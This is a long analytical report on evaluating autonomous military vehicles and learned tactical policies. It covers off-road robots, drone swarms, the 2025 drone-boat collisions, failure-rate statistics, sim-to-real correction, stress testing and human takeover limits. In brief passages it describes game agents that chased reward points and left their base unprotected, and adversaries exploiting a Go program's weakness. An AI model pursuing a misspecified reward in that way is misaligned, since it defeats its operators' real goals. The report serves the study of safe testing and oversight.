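| *TravSUITE* | Cost of crossing the ground | MPPI planner with a hand-written vehicle model |
| Viswanath and colleagues | Long-range map of passable ground | Separate local planner |
| *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* | Which nearby ground is passable | Separate motion planner |
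| *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* | None reported in the controller | Predictive steering control and a conventional speed controller |

The learned parts train largely on real terrain, so the main question is how well they handle different terrain, rather than whether they transfer from a simulator. The 5.5 km system learns by treating any ground the vehicle drove on as passable. Good drivers avoid swamps, so their recordings contain few examples of driving through one, and the software may have trouble telling impassable ground from ground that nobody happened to cross.

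Young says a model that once took weeks to retrain for new terrain now takes a day. That helps an army that has to move quickly, but it leaves less time to test the new model.

The planner's vehicle model can be wrong in the same ways as a simulator. In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023), a planner that ignored wheel slip predicted that its commanded speed would send the vehicle into the air at the top of a rise, so it slowed down more than necessary. This error made the vehicle slower instead of causing a crash, so it would not show up in a count of crashes.

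### How teams count interventions

The *TravSUITE* tests took place on a 1.4 km course with snow on the ground. When a safety operator intervened, they drove the vehicle past the obstacle by remote control and then let the software continue. The researchers counted collisions separately from cases where the vehicle stopped making progress, because better planning could fix many of those cases.

Under the stricter rule used in the *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* trials, the safety driver could intervene only by taking full control, which ended the trial. A vehicle that got stuck once in 10 km would have a low intervention rate under the first rule but would fail the trial under the second, so the two results are not comparable.

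On seven routes, the overhead map that Viswanath and colleagues trained reduced interventions by about 85% compared with a local planner alone. The routes were within 5.5% of the length of those that people drove. The improvement makes sense because on-board sensors cannot detect that a valley is a dead end. In a war, though, the images may be out of date. Young warns that shelling or abandoned vehicles could have changed the ground since the map was made.

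### Trials with soldiers in 2025 and 2026

Overland AI, a company that grew out of RACER research at the University of Washington, makes a four-wheeled supply vehicle called ULTRA. US soldiers tested it in the country of Georgia in July 2025. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype*, the soldiers could supervise it while it had a connection, and could program it in advance for two navigation tasks, traveling in a pattern or to a location.

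ASDNews' *Overland AI completes successful deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026) reports that four ULTRAs joined a brigade of the division in a large training exercise in 2026, operating across more than 10 km. Military Aerospace's *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* reports that two more crossed berms, ditches and minefields during breaching and fire-support drills in Morocco. Both accounts come from the maker, and neither reports how often a soldier had to help.

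The US military is already buying autonomous ground vehicles. The Marine Corps awarded a $20 million production contract for them in June 2026, according to *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026). *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that the Army chose six companies in August to build prototypes that carry supplies and evacuate casualties. These prototypes are for transport, so they need to drive well but don't need a policy for outmanoeuvring an enemy.

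### No public test of learned tactics on a tank

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated a learned tactical policy controlling a tank or similar combat vehicle. Armies may have tested one in secret. The published trials show vehicles driving, navigating and detecting things.

Young called detecting and avoiding enemy forces a "next-level skill" that would typically need different sensors and algorithms. RACER began work on tactics in late 2023, with advice from soldiers. One aim was to keep vehicles from silhouetting themselves on a hilltop. A conventional planner could do that by penalizing exposed ground, without training against an opponent.

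The demonstration that came closest to tactics on a combat-like vehicle took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four RACER vehicles searching for simulated enemies. One vehicle climbed a hill while the others waited, and it stopped when it detected a possible target. Two others then moved up to support it before a simulated rocket strike.

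商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese report, adds that an operator had sent the team to investigate after seeing satellite images, and that the lead vehicle stopped to wait for instructions. Jason Gregory of DARPA said the vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves but would not fire until a person gave the order. Neither report says whether the supporting vehicles' moves were learned, scripted or ordered, or describes an opponent who fought back. The demonstration is therefore evidence that satellites, vehicles and an operator can work together, but it is little evidence of tactical skill. DARPA planned another test in December to get feedback from soldiers.

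A ground robot can move tactically without a learned policy. Johns Hopkins APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors* describes robots that had to reach a location undetected, starting with limited information about their surroundings. The laboratory credits agentic AI and work on graph theory, which represents places as points and the routes between them as lines. A planner can search such a graph for a concealed route without trial-and-error training. Anyone assessing a "tactical" ground robot should find out whether its moves come from a planner or a learned policy, because the two need different tests.

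### What simulated tank battles leave out

Researchers have trained agents to fight tank battles, but mostly in games. In *BattleAgentBench* (2024), a test for language models, tanks move up, down, left or right on a flat square map. The map is 16 tanks wide, or about 130 metres if a tank is 8 metres long. That is about half the distance at which the simulated rocket at Fort Knox hit its target (about 270 metres). *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) uses a board of hexagons and gives each unit seven possible actions.

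*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) uses a more realistic scenario, designed by Army experts, in which an armoured force with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles has to cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points. The researchers rebuilt it in the video game StarCraft II, scaling the speed, range and damage of the game's units to resemble the real equipment. Agents can learn something about where and when to cross, but the game does not model tracks slipping on a bank, dust covering a camera, or a tank getting stuck in ground churned up by the tanks ahead of it.

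Such omissions can reverse a tactical choice. Suppose one crossing takes 4 minutes and another takes 6. Other things being equal, a policy trained on a map where both are always passable will choose the first. If real vehicles get stuck at the first crossing 20% of the time and need 30 minutes to recover, its average crossing time is 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 minutes, and the second crossing is better.

Some of these games contain real tactical problems. *TABX* (2026) includes scenarios about dangerous terrain and about short-range units facing long-range ones, although it represents terrain as zones. Rewards can also encourage bad tactics, however realistic the physics is. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human Strategies* (2018), agents earned 10 points for each enemy tank they destroyed. They chased enemies and left their own base unprotected, even though losing the base ended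 the game.

A policy from one of these games might choose between routes for a tank, but software like RACER's would have to do the driving. Developers would first need to add the real vehicle's measured travel times and breakdown rates to the game.

### Small drones

A small drone has no room for a safety pilot, but it costs little to replace after a crash. Over an empty range, a team can let the drone fail and learn how it failed, whereas a fighter's crew would have to intervene before the failure ran its course.

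Armies want to use drones in large groups. DARPA's OFFSET programme, which began in 2017, held six field experiments with swarms of air and ground robots, and DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last one. Even if each drone has only a 1% chance of a fault on a flight, a group of 100 will have at least one faulty drone on 63% of flights, assuming the faults are independent. Often they are not, because every drone may carry the same weights. An unfamiliar kind of smoke could then mislead all 100 at once, and testing one drone at a time would not show this.

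In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides use drones with some autonomy on board. This autonomy is commonly used to find the way without satellite navigation, and to keep the drone on course during its final approach to a target a person has already selected. In both cases people have made the main tactical decisions, such as where to go and whether to attack. Wartime use can show that inexpensive cameras and computers keep working under jamming, but it does not show that a drone can learn to outmanoeuvre an enemy.

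Success rates from the war also need careful interpretation, because they often come from manufacturers or from units that use the drones, and they depend on the pilot's skill and the strength of the jamming as well as on the software. A fair test would be to fly the same drones with the aid on and off, against the same jamming.

### The 2025 drone-boat accidents

Two accidents in US Navy tests in the summer of 2025 are among the best-documented failures of uncrewed military vehicles. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the acceleration to an inadvertent command from a test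 participant.

Weeks later, off California, a Saronic boat stopped unexpectedly. While Navy operators were trying to diagnose a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit the stopped boat at speed and rode over its foredeck. Reuters reporter Jeans obtained videos of the collision.

One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. No official investigation has publicly confirmed this account. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes, and a spokesperson said only that the tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry."

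Dawn (2025) reports that after the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

| Problem | Reported cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road planner slows too much at the top of a rise | Its model ignores wheel slip | Transfer: wrong model of the vehicle |
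| RACER software has no category for barbed wire | Its categories do not cover everything on the terrain | Transfer: unfamiliar surroundings |
| Towed boat accelerates | Inadvertent command and poor communication between software systems | Operator and integration |
| Stopped boat is struck | Software failure and human error | Integration and operator, partly unexplained |

The published accounts of the boats don't suggest that a learned policy behaved differently at sea than in simulation. More realistic simulated waves would probably not have prevented the towing accident. A hardware-in-the-loop test might have, if the team had sent the boat a wrong command while its software was in its towing state. A physical way to disable the engine during a tow would protect the crew even if all the software failed.

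The cause of the collision is harder to identify, because the reports do not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stationary one. Its sensors may have missed the other boat, its software may have detected it too late, or collision avoidance may have been switched off for the test. Only the first two could be transfer failures. It should be possible to tell from the boat's logs which of the three happened.

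## Working out how much the tests prove

A policy that fails in one encounter out of ten has a 23% chance of getting through 14 encounters without a failure. A policy can therefore pass every test and still have a fairly high failure rate.

### What a run without failures establishes

If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

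p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this limit, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | A military trial of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% | Guardrails test points on the X-62A |
| 21 | 13.3% | X-62A flights in 2022 and 2023 |
| 27 | 10.5% | Have Heat intercepts |
| 100 | 3.0% | |

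For long runs the limit is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many trials. A single failure raises it considerably. If Have Heat made 28 attempts and one failed, the limit is about 16%.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one aircraft flying day and night. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft. Demonstrating that through flight tests alone would take three billion hours. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the whole fleet would need 40 years to fly three billion hours.

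### Why military test points prove less than this

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the policy will face in use, but test teams choose their test points. Katz and colleagues describe two major flight tests of ACAS Xa, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters. If none had ended in a near-collision, the formula would put the limit at 1.1%. But the team could fly only encounters in which the aircraft stayed safely apart, so the tests could hardly have produced a near-collision whatever the software did. Katz and colleagues state that such tests are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements. The tests did expose several performance problems and give the team data for correcting its simulations.

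Trials also have to be independent. To keep trials of a robot arm independent, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, restarted the arm and let it cool for at least a minute for every trial. Encounters on the same flight share weather, sensor calibration and an opposing pilot. In the extreme case where these conditions decide every outcome, 100 clean encounters over ten flights count as only ten trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 3%.

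Changes to the software reduce the count further. In the earlier example, only ten of 210 encounters used the final policy, so even if all 210 were clean, the limit for that policy would also be 26%. Counting all 210 would give a misleading 1.4%.

Finally, safety pilots and monitors prevent many of the outcomes the team is counting. Suppose a policy flies 100 encounters without a collision, but the safety pilot takes over in four of them. The formula gives a limit of 3.0% on the collision rate, but this describes the policy and the pilot together, and an uncrewed version of the aircraft would not have the pilot. If all four encounters would otherwise have ended in a collision, the limit for the policy alone is about 9%.

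### What to count instead

A test report should give the number of attempts and every intervention, including those by the monitor, takeovers by the safety pilot, and encounters called off by someone on the ground. For each intervention, the team can start a simulation from the recorded state and let the policy continue. This separates necessary interventions from cautious ones, to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

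Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so fewer trials are needed to measure them. Civil aviation counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten of these events is a collision. If 100 randomly chosen encounters contain no near miss, the upper limit is 3.0% for the near-miss rate and about 0.3% for the collision rate. That ratio comes from civil traffic, however, and a larger share of near misses may be collisions when fighters deliberately point at each other. The minimum separation in a dogfight test is a more natural threshold. Recording the closest distance in every encounter is better still, because it shows how much room the policy usually leaves.

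Developers can measure how much a policy's monitor contributes by adapting the risk ratio, which civil regulators accept for collision avoidance systems. This is the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. To calculate the equivalent for a monitor, developers can simulate the same encounters with the monitor on and off. Earlier studies estimated that TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft carry it and respond to its advice, but only about 8 if one does. An enemy aircraft will not cooperate, so tests between two cooperating aircraft overstate the monitor's benefit.

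### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated trials can add to the evidence from real ones if the team runs some of the same encounters both ways. Suppose a drone keeps its target in view 60% of the time in 20 real encounters and 70% in simulated copies of them. The simulator therefore overstates the drone's performance by about 10 percentage points. If 10,000 further simulated encounters average 66%, the original 20 were slightly easier than usual, and subtracting the simulator's error gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

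Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive how much this helps. They scale the correction to make the estimate as precise as possible, and its variance is then

Var = (σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² k / (k + n))

where σ² is the variance of the real scores, n is the number of pairs, k is the number of extra simulated runs, and ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores in the pairs. With ample simulation, the last bracket approaches 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.9, 20 real runs estimate the average about as precisely as 20 / (1 − 0.81) = 105 real runs would without simulation. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only 27.

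Two groups have measured the benefit on real machines. Luo and colleagues tested a four-legged robot and a self-driving car, which they scored by its distance to the nearest other vehicle. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects.

| Test | Correlation | Paired real runs | Real runs needed without simulation |
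|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 0.995 | 138 | 807 |
| Arm, first policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.72 | 60 | About 80 |
| Arm, second policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.59 | 60 | About 75 |
| Four-legged robot (Luo and colleagues) | 0.07 | 200 | About 200 |
| Arm, second policy, easier positions (Badithela and colleagues) | −0.05 | 60 | No more than 60 |

The four-legged robot is the closest to a tactical policy, because its policy was also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. How well it followed a command in simulation barely predicted how well it would follow the same command in reality. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but they could no longer use those 50 pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by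 only about 6%.

The arm results also fell short of the formula, which gives 60 pairs a value of about 115 real runs when the correlation is 0.72 and there are 700 extra simulated runs. The pairs were worth about 80. One reason is that Badithela and colleagues used a method whose error margins are guaranteed to hold even for small samples. They warn that the margins used with methods like that of Luo and colleagues can be too narrow when there are few pairs. A correlation measured in a small sample is also uncertain. If 20 pairs show a correlation of 0.9, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, making the 20 runs worth between about 47 and 255. An evaluator shouldn't accept the figure of 105 without asking how the developers know the correlation.

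The correlation between simulated and real results across several policies checks whether a simulator ranks them correctly, but the simulator's success rates can still be wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the correlation across three policies for stacking dishes was 0.88, yet one policy that succeeded in every real trial succeeded in only 34% of simulated ones. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 across six policy-task combinations, and its simulator tended to overestimate success. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that when a learned model replaces the physics simulator and another model scores the results, the estimate inherits the errors of both.

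Another approach, from Mahboob and colleagues, does not need an accurate simulator. It starts with a large set of simulators whose predictions differ. Before each real trial, the method combines their predictions into a bet on whether the result will be above or below the average so far, and the size of the bet determines how much weight the result gets. Simulators that predict well gain more influence over the bets. In tests with 30 real trials of the robot arm, most sets of simulators gave a better estimate of its placement error than a simple average did, even though the simulators were only made-up probability distributions. A deliberately biased set did not help. There is no proof of how closely the practical version of the method approaches the ideal one, so it is better suited to planning tests than to certifying a vehicle.

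Testers can also choose real trials more efficiently by using the results so far to pick the next one. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for up to 100 trials, choosing among combinations of camera angle, table height and object position.

### Why this helps little with rare failures

All these methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say theirs does not cover the rare, extreme cases that matter for safety. Suppose a policy crashes once in 1,000 real encounters. Twenty real runs have only a 2% chance of including a crash. If neither those runs nor their 20 simulated counterparts include a crash, the measured difference between simulation and reality is zero, and the "corrected" crash rate is the same as the simulator's. No correlation can be calculated either, because the scores do not vary.

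The pairs set only a weak limit on what the simulator might be missing. After 20 clean pairs, real crashes that the simulator fails to predict could still occur in up to 13.9% of encounters, and ten million more simulated runs would not lower that figure.

### Searching for failures

Developers can at least find the rare failures that a simulator does contain. Random simulation is slow at this. If a failure happens once in a billion encounters, a reliable estimate takes billions of runs. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

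p_fail = (1/n) Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one simulated encounter, fail is 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p is how likely the encounter is in normal use, and q is how likely the developers have made it. Suppose a severe gust occurs in one encounter in 1,000 and causes a crash half the time. The developers simulate 1,000 encounters with a gust in half of them and get about 250 crashes. Each counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, which gives a crash rate of one in 2,000. Without importance sampling, 1,000 runs would probably have contained no crash.

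Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres, and learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

G = Σₜ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + (R if the system fails, −d if it does not)

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t, p is its probability in situation sₜ, R is a bonus and d is how far the system was from failing. The first term matters because almost any aircraft can be made to collide if the other pilot behaves absurdly enough. It steers the search towards failures that could plausibly happen.

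*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, with d as the distance between the aircraft. The search covered 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one of the 18, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. A search with three aircraft found cases in which all three received conflicting instructions and none got out of the way. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

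The search was designed to cause failures, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 0.017% of almost six million random encounters from the same model of air traffic. A search that finds no failures does not prove that a policy is safe. The search may have been too short, or a failure may depend on something the simulator lacks.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and the older TCAS does not. They found 28, compared with 39 when they searched for the reverse. Developers of a tactical policy could use this kind of search after retraining to find situations that the previous version handled and the new one does not, since a higher average score could easily hide them.

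### How simulator errors carry over

A simulated failure rate depends on how often the simulator produces each dangerous condition and on what happens next, and either can be simulated inaccurately. In the gust example, if severe gusts really occur in one encounter in 100, the true crash rate is one in 200, ten times the estimate. Running more simulations would reduce the estimate's statistical uncertainty but would not correct this error.

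A simulator can miss real failures, or it can report failures that do not happen in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem false confidence and the second false alarms. The stress tests of ACAS X may have had both. Lee and colleagues believe that some of the sudden manoeuvres behind the near misses they found are even rarer in reality than the simulator predicts, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that make real pilots more careful. The simulator also gave the aircraft noiseless sensors, so the tests could not reveal failures caused by sensor noise.

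To check a simulator, a team has to compare its pass and fail verdicts with results from real tests. Showing that the simulated images or movements look right is not enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests and found that only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. For a fighter, the team could take failures that a search found in simulation, fly them with an extra few thousand feet of altitude between the aircraft, and check whether the policy makes the same mistake.

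A further problem for a tactical policy is that nobody knows the probabilities p for an enemy. The air traffic models used to test ACAS X came from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States, but no comparable record exists of how an enemy will fight a new kind of opponent. He and colleagues suggest treating such behaviour as adversarial, which means testing against the worst an opponent could reasonably do. The result is a failure rate for a stated set of enemy abilities, so its reliability depends on how well that set was chosen.

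### When evidence expires

Test results describe one policy on one vehicle under certain conditions, so they lose value when any of these changes.

| Change | What no longer holds | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the policy | Results about its tactics and failure rate | Tests of the vehicle and the interface |
| The vehicle gets a new sensor | Results that depended on the old sensor's errors, including the paired runs | Tests of how the vehicle responds to commands |
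| The vehicle moves to new terrain | The overall failure rate | Results for conditions found in both places |
| The enemy changes tactics | Win rates and failure rates against the old tactics | Tests of the vehicle's physical limits |

Retraining is the most frequent of these changes. After retraining, a team has to rerun the old simulated tests and also repeat the real test in each pair, because the correlation between simulated and real results was measured on the old policy. Katz and colleagues report that, in civil aviation, even minor changes to the rules in TCAS need extensive analysis before approval because their effects are hard to predict. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between changes and new evaluations.

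**New terrain** shows why results should be recorded by condition. Suppose a ground vehicle completes 100 trials without a failure, five of them on mud. The limit is 3.0% for that mix of ground but 45% for mud alone, because five trials are so few. If the vehicle is then used on mostly muddy ground, 45% is the relevant figure.

Test results can also become outdated even if nobody changes the vehicles or the policy, because parts wear. A fleet that passed its tests when new needs to repeat some of them later.

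A policy has no fixed failure rate against an enemy who adapts. A weakness that appears in one random encounter in 10,000 is unlikely to show up in any affordable number of trials. Once an opponent discovers it, as the attackers trained against the Go program KataGo did, it can appear in every encounter. The evidence that a policy can withstand such an opponent is how hard skilled people and search programs have tried to beat the current version, and that evidence starts to go out of date when the enemy first sees the policy in action.

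Monitoring in service can reveal when earlier test results no longer apply. The collision-avoidance systems TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a report whenever they issue an instruction to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators collect these reports to look for problems. A combat vehicle may have to avoid transmitting and store its records until it returns. Vehicles that do not return leave no records, so combat data will tend to undercount the worst failures.

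## Handing tactical control to the machine and taking it back

Even after a policy tests well, a commander still has to decide how much control to give it. At handover, the commander can separately delegate the choice of manoeuvre, its timing, the acceptance of risk and possibly the use of weapons. The War Zone reports that in test flights led by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, a controller aboard one jet ordered two L-29 jets with AI flight software to engage simulated enemy fighters. Other trials divided the decisions between people and software differently.

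| Trial | What the software controlled | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Have Remy on the X-62A | Evasive manoeuvres until the run ended | Which agent to use and when to start |
| Gripen E with Centaur | Manoeuvres against the other aircraft | When to fire |
| L-29 flights | The engagement | Whether to engage |
| RACER vehicles at Fort Knox | Driving and detecting targets | Where to send the team and whether to fire |

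A commander can unknowingly hand over the decision about how much risk to accept. Under the simple dogfight reward described earlier, a policy attacks whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 / (1 + c), where c is the collision penalty. An engineer who sets c to 99 has accepted up to a 1% chance of collision in every attack, whether or not the commander agreed.

Requiring a pilot to approve each shot can also give the pilot less control than it seems to, because the policy's approach determines how long the pilot has to decide. The simulated gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials worked at ranges of 500 to 3,000 feet. If a policy attacks head-on and the aircraft close at 1,200 mph, they cross that zone in 1.4 seconds, and the pilot can do little more than agree. If it approaches from behind, closing at 100 feet per second, the pilot has 25 seconds.

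Orders can limit delegated control by place, time and task. For example, an aircraft might be allowed to intercept one particular aircraft inside a 40-kilometre box within the next ten minutes, but not to fire. The time limit is the most dependable because it needs only a clock. The place limit can fail if jamming corrupts the aircraft's estimate of its position, and the task limit fails if the policy follows the wrong aircraft.

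### Whose speed was 1,200 mph?

Whether a person can supervise a dogfight depends on how fast the aircraft approach each other, and sources disagree about the best-known figure. In a video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a Test Pilot School officer says that the X-62A and its opponent got "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Kohler repeats the figure without explaining it. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) treats it as the jets' own speed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew at Mach 2. Smithsonian Magazine's *Up to Speed* (2024) describes aircraft flying at each other at 1,200 mph, which suggests a closing speed.

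The aircraft's speed limit supports the last reading. Thurling and Landers (2001), in *VISTA*, give a limit of 440 knots while the X-62A's simulation system is engaged. This is calibrated airspeed, which is based on air pressure and understates the true speed at altitude. It corresponds to about 580 mph at 10,000 feet and 660 mph at 20,000 feet, so two aircraft at that limit would close head-on at roughly 1,150 to 1,300 mph. A single aircraft within the limit could not reach 1,200 mph at any altitude up to 50,000 feet. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reports a speed of just over 550 mph for the X-62A in a later dogfight.

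The limit dates from 2001 and may have changed. The 1,200 mph figure is almost certainly a closing speed, equal to 1,760 feet per second. At that speed, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in 1.1 seconds. They would take 0.6 seconds to reach the 1,000-foot minimum separation that Shield AI describes. If each aircraft flew at 1,200 mph, these times would halve.

### How long a person needs to take over

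Most published takeover times come from drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collects experiments, mostly done in simulators, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds and individual results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also cites an experiment in which drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake at an obvious red stop sign. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) calculates an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from carmakers' reports on real vehicles.

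Taking over is only the start, because the aircraft still has to move out of the way. If v is the closing speed, t the takeover time, y the sideways distance needed and a the sideways acceleration, the pilot has to start reacting at a distance of

d = v ( t + √(2y / a) )

To miss by 500 feet with a level 5 g turn, an aircraft needs about 2.5 seconds after the pilot acts.

| Takeover time | Distance closed before the pilot acts | Distance at which the pilot must start reacting |
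|---|---|---|
| 0.87 s, obvious signal | 1,500 ft | 6,000 ft |
| 1.14 s, average in real cars | 2,000 ft | 6,400 ft |
| 2.72 s, average across experiments | 4,800 ft | 9,200 ft |
| 7 s, the minimum for a fully distracted driver, according to one review | 12,300 ft | 16,800 ft |

The calculation assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on, and it leaves out the time needed to roll into the turn. A safety pilot who expects trouble may well be faster than an average driver. But the experiments measure time from an alert or a visible hazard, and a policy that chooses a bad manoeuvre gives no alert. In a review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* found that alerts shortened takeover times by about 65%. Zhang and colleagues found that visual tasks and handheld devices lengthened them, so a pilot who is supposed to manage a wider battle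 on a screen while the policy flies may also be slower to take over. Averages also don't show how long the slowest people take, and those people matter most for safety.

When the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart, a supervisor cannot prevent a collision. Preventing one depends on the limits that engineers and pilots set before the flight, and on the human opponent, who can turn away. At five miles, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting, so the supervisor has time to call off the pass.

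People therefore have to set the boundary, the minimum separation and altitude, and the direction of an emergency turn beforehand, along with any permission to fire during a pass that lasts a second or two. A person can still interrupt slower decisions, such as whether to start an engagement or turn back for another pass, which distant aircraft to approach and when to go home.

Ground vehicles are slower, but their hazards appear at shorter range. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels 27 metres in 2.72 seconds and needs another 12.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². To stop in time, a supervisor would have to notice a ditch 40 metres ahead, where the sensor in the earlier ditch example would see only the top 5 cm of the far wall. The supervisor can change the route but can't be relied on to keep the vehicle from falling into a ditch.

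Handing control back needs planning too. The switch in a VENOM F-16 lets the pilot take over at once, but the pilot still has to work out what the aircraft is doing. Liang and colleagues recommend giving a driver the predicted takeover time plus a buffer, but not too long a buffer, because people may treat very early requests as false alarms. An aircraft can gain some of this time by breaking off and levelling its wings before it asks the pilot to take over.

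### Measuring trust in the cockpit

A supervisor needs to trust a policy enough to let good manoeuvres continue, but not so much that they miss bad ones. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) compares air combat with self-driving cars. Car companies spent about 20 years testing thousands of vehicles under human supervision, while the Air Force had one suitable aircraft and very few flight hours. He proposes converting whole squadrons into test aircraft and measuring how long the software flies before a person takes over (hours per disengagement).

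That number depends on the pilot as well as the software. Suppose a test team plants faults in 10 of 100 encounters. One pilot interrupts 9 of the faulty encounters and 5 of the sound ones. Another interrupts 2 faulty ones and 1 sound one. The second pilot disengages the software 3 times instead of 14, so the software appears almost five times as reliable, even though this pilot missed 8 of the 10 faults. To detect overtrust, a team has to know when the policy was wrong.

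DARPA's ACE programme studied trust in flight. DARPA reports that test pilots flew L-29 jets at the University of Iowa with sensors recording their physical responses, and that the Test Pilot School held a simulator trial in January 2023. DARPA gives no results for either. University of Iowa researchers and their colleagues have published several related studies, though some name neither ACE nor the aircraft.

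In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots managed a mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in dogfights. The researchers tracked how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked across to check on it and how hard they were working. These measures could indicate trust in real time, but the researchers left it to later work to determine whether the pilots trusted the agent too much or too little.

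In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2022), Lyons, Highland and colleagues had six test pilot students rate an agent that gave directions, which a human pilot carried out. The ratings changed with the opponent's difficulty, so trust built against easy opponents may not last against a difficult one.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and other tasks. With it, pilots performed better, trusted the agents more and had a lower mental workload. However, the agents only appeared to control the aircraft. More trust is also an improvement only if the pilots trusted the agents too little to begin with. ACE paid for part of the study.

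Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, propose comparing a pilot's measured trust with the software's past performance in similar situations. The comparison would help distinguish overtrust from justified trust if the record contains enough similar situations.

### Patriot in 2003

Two friendly-fire accidents in the Iraq war show that people can fail to catch a machine's mistake even when they have time. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

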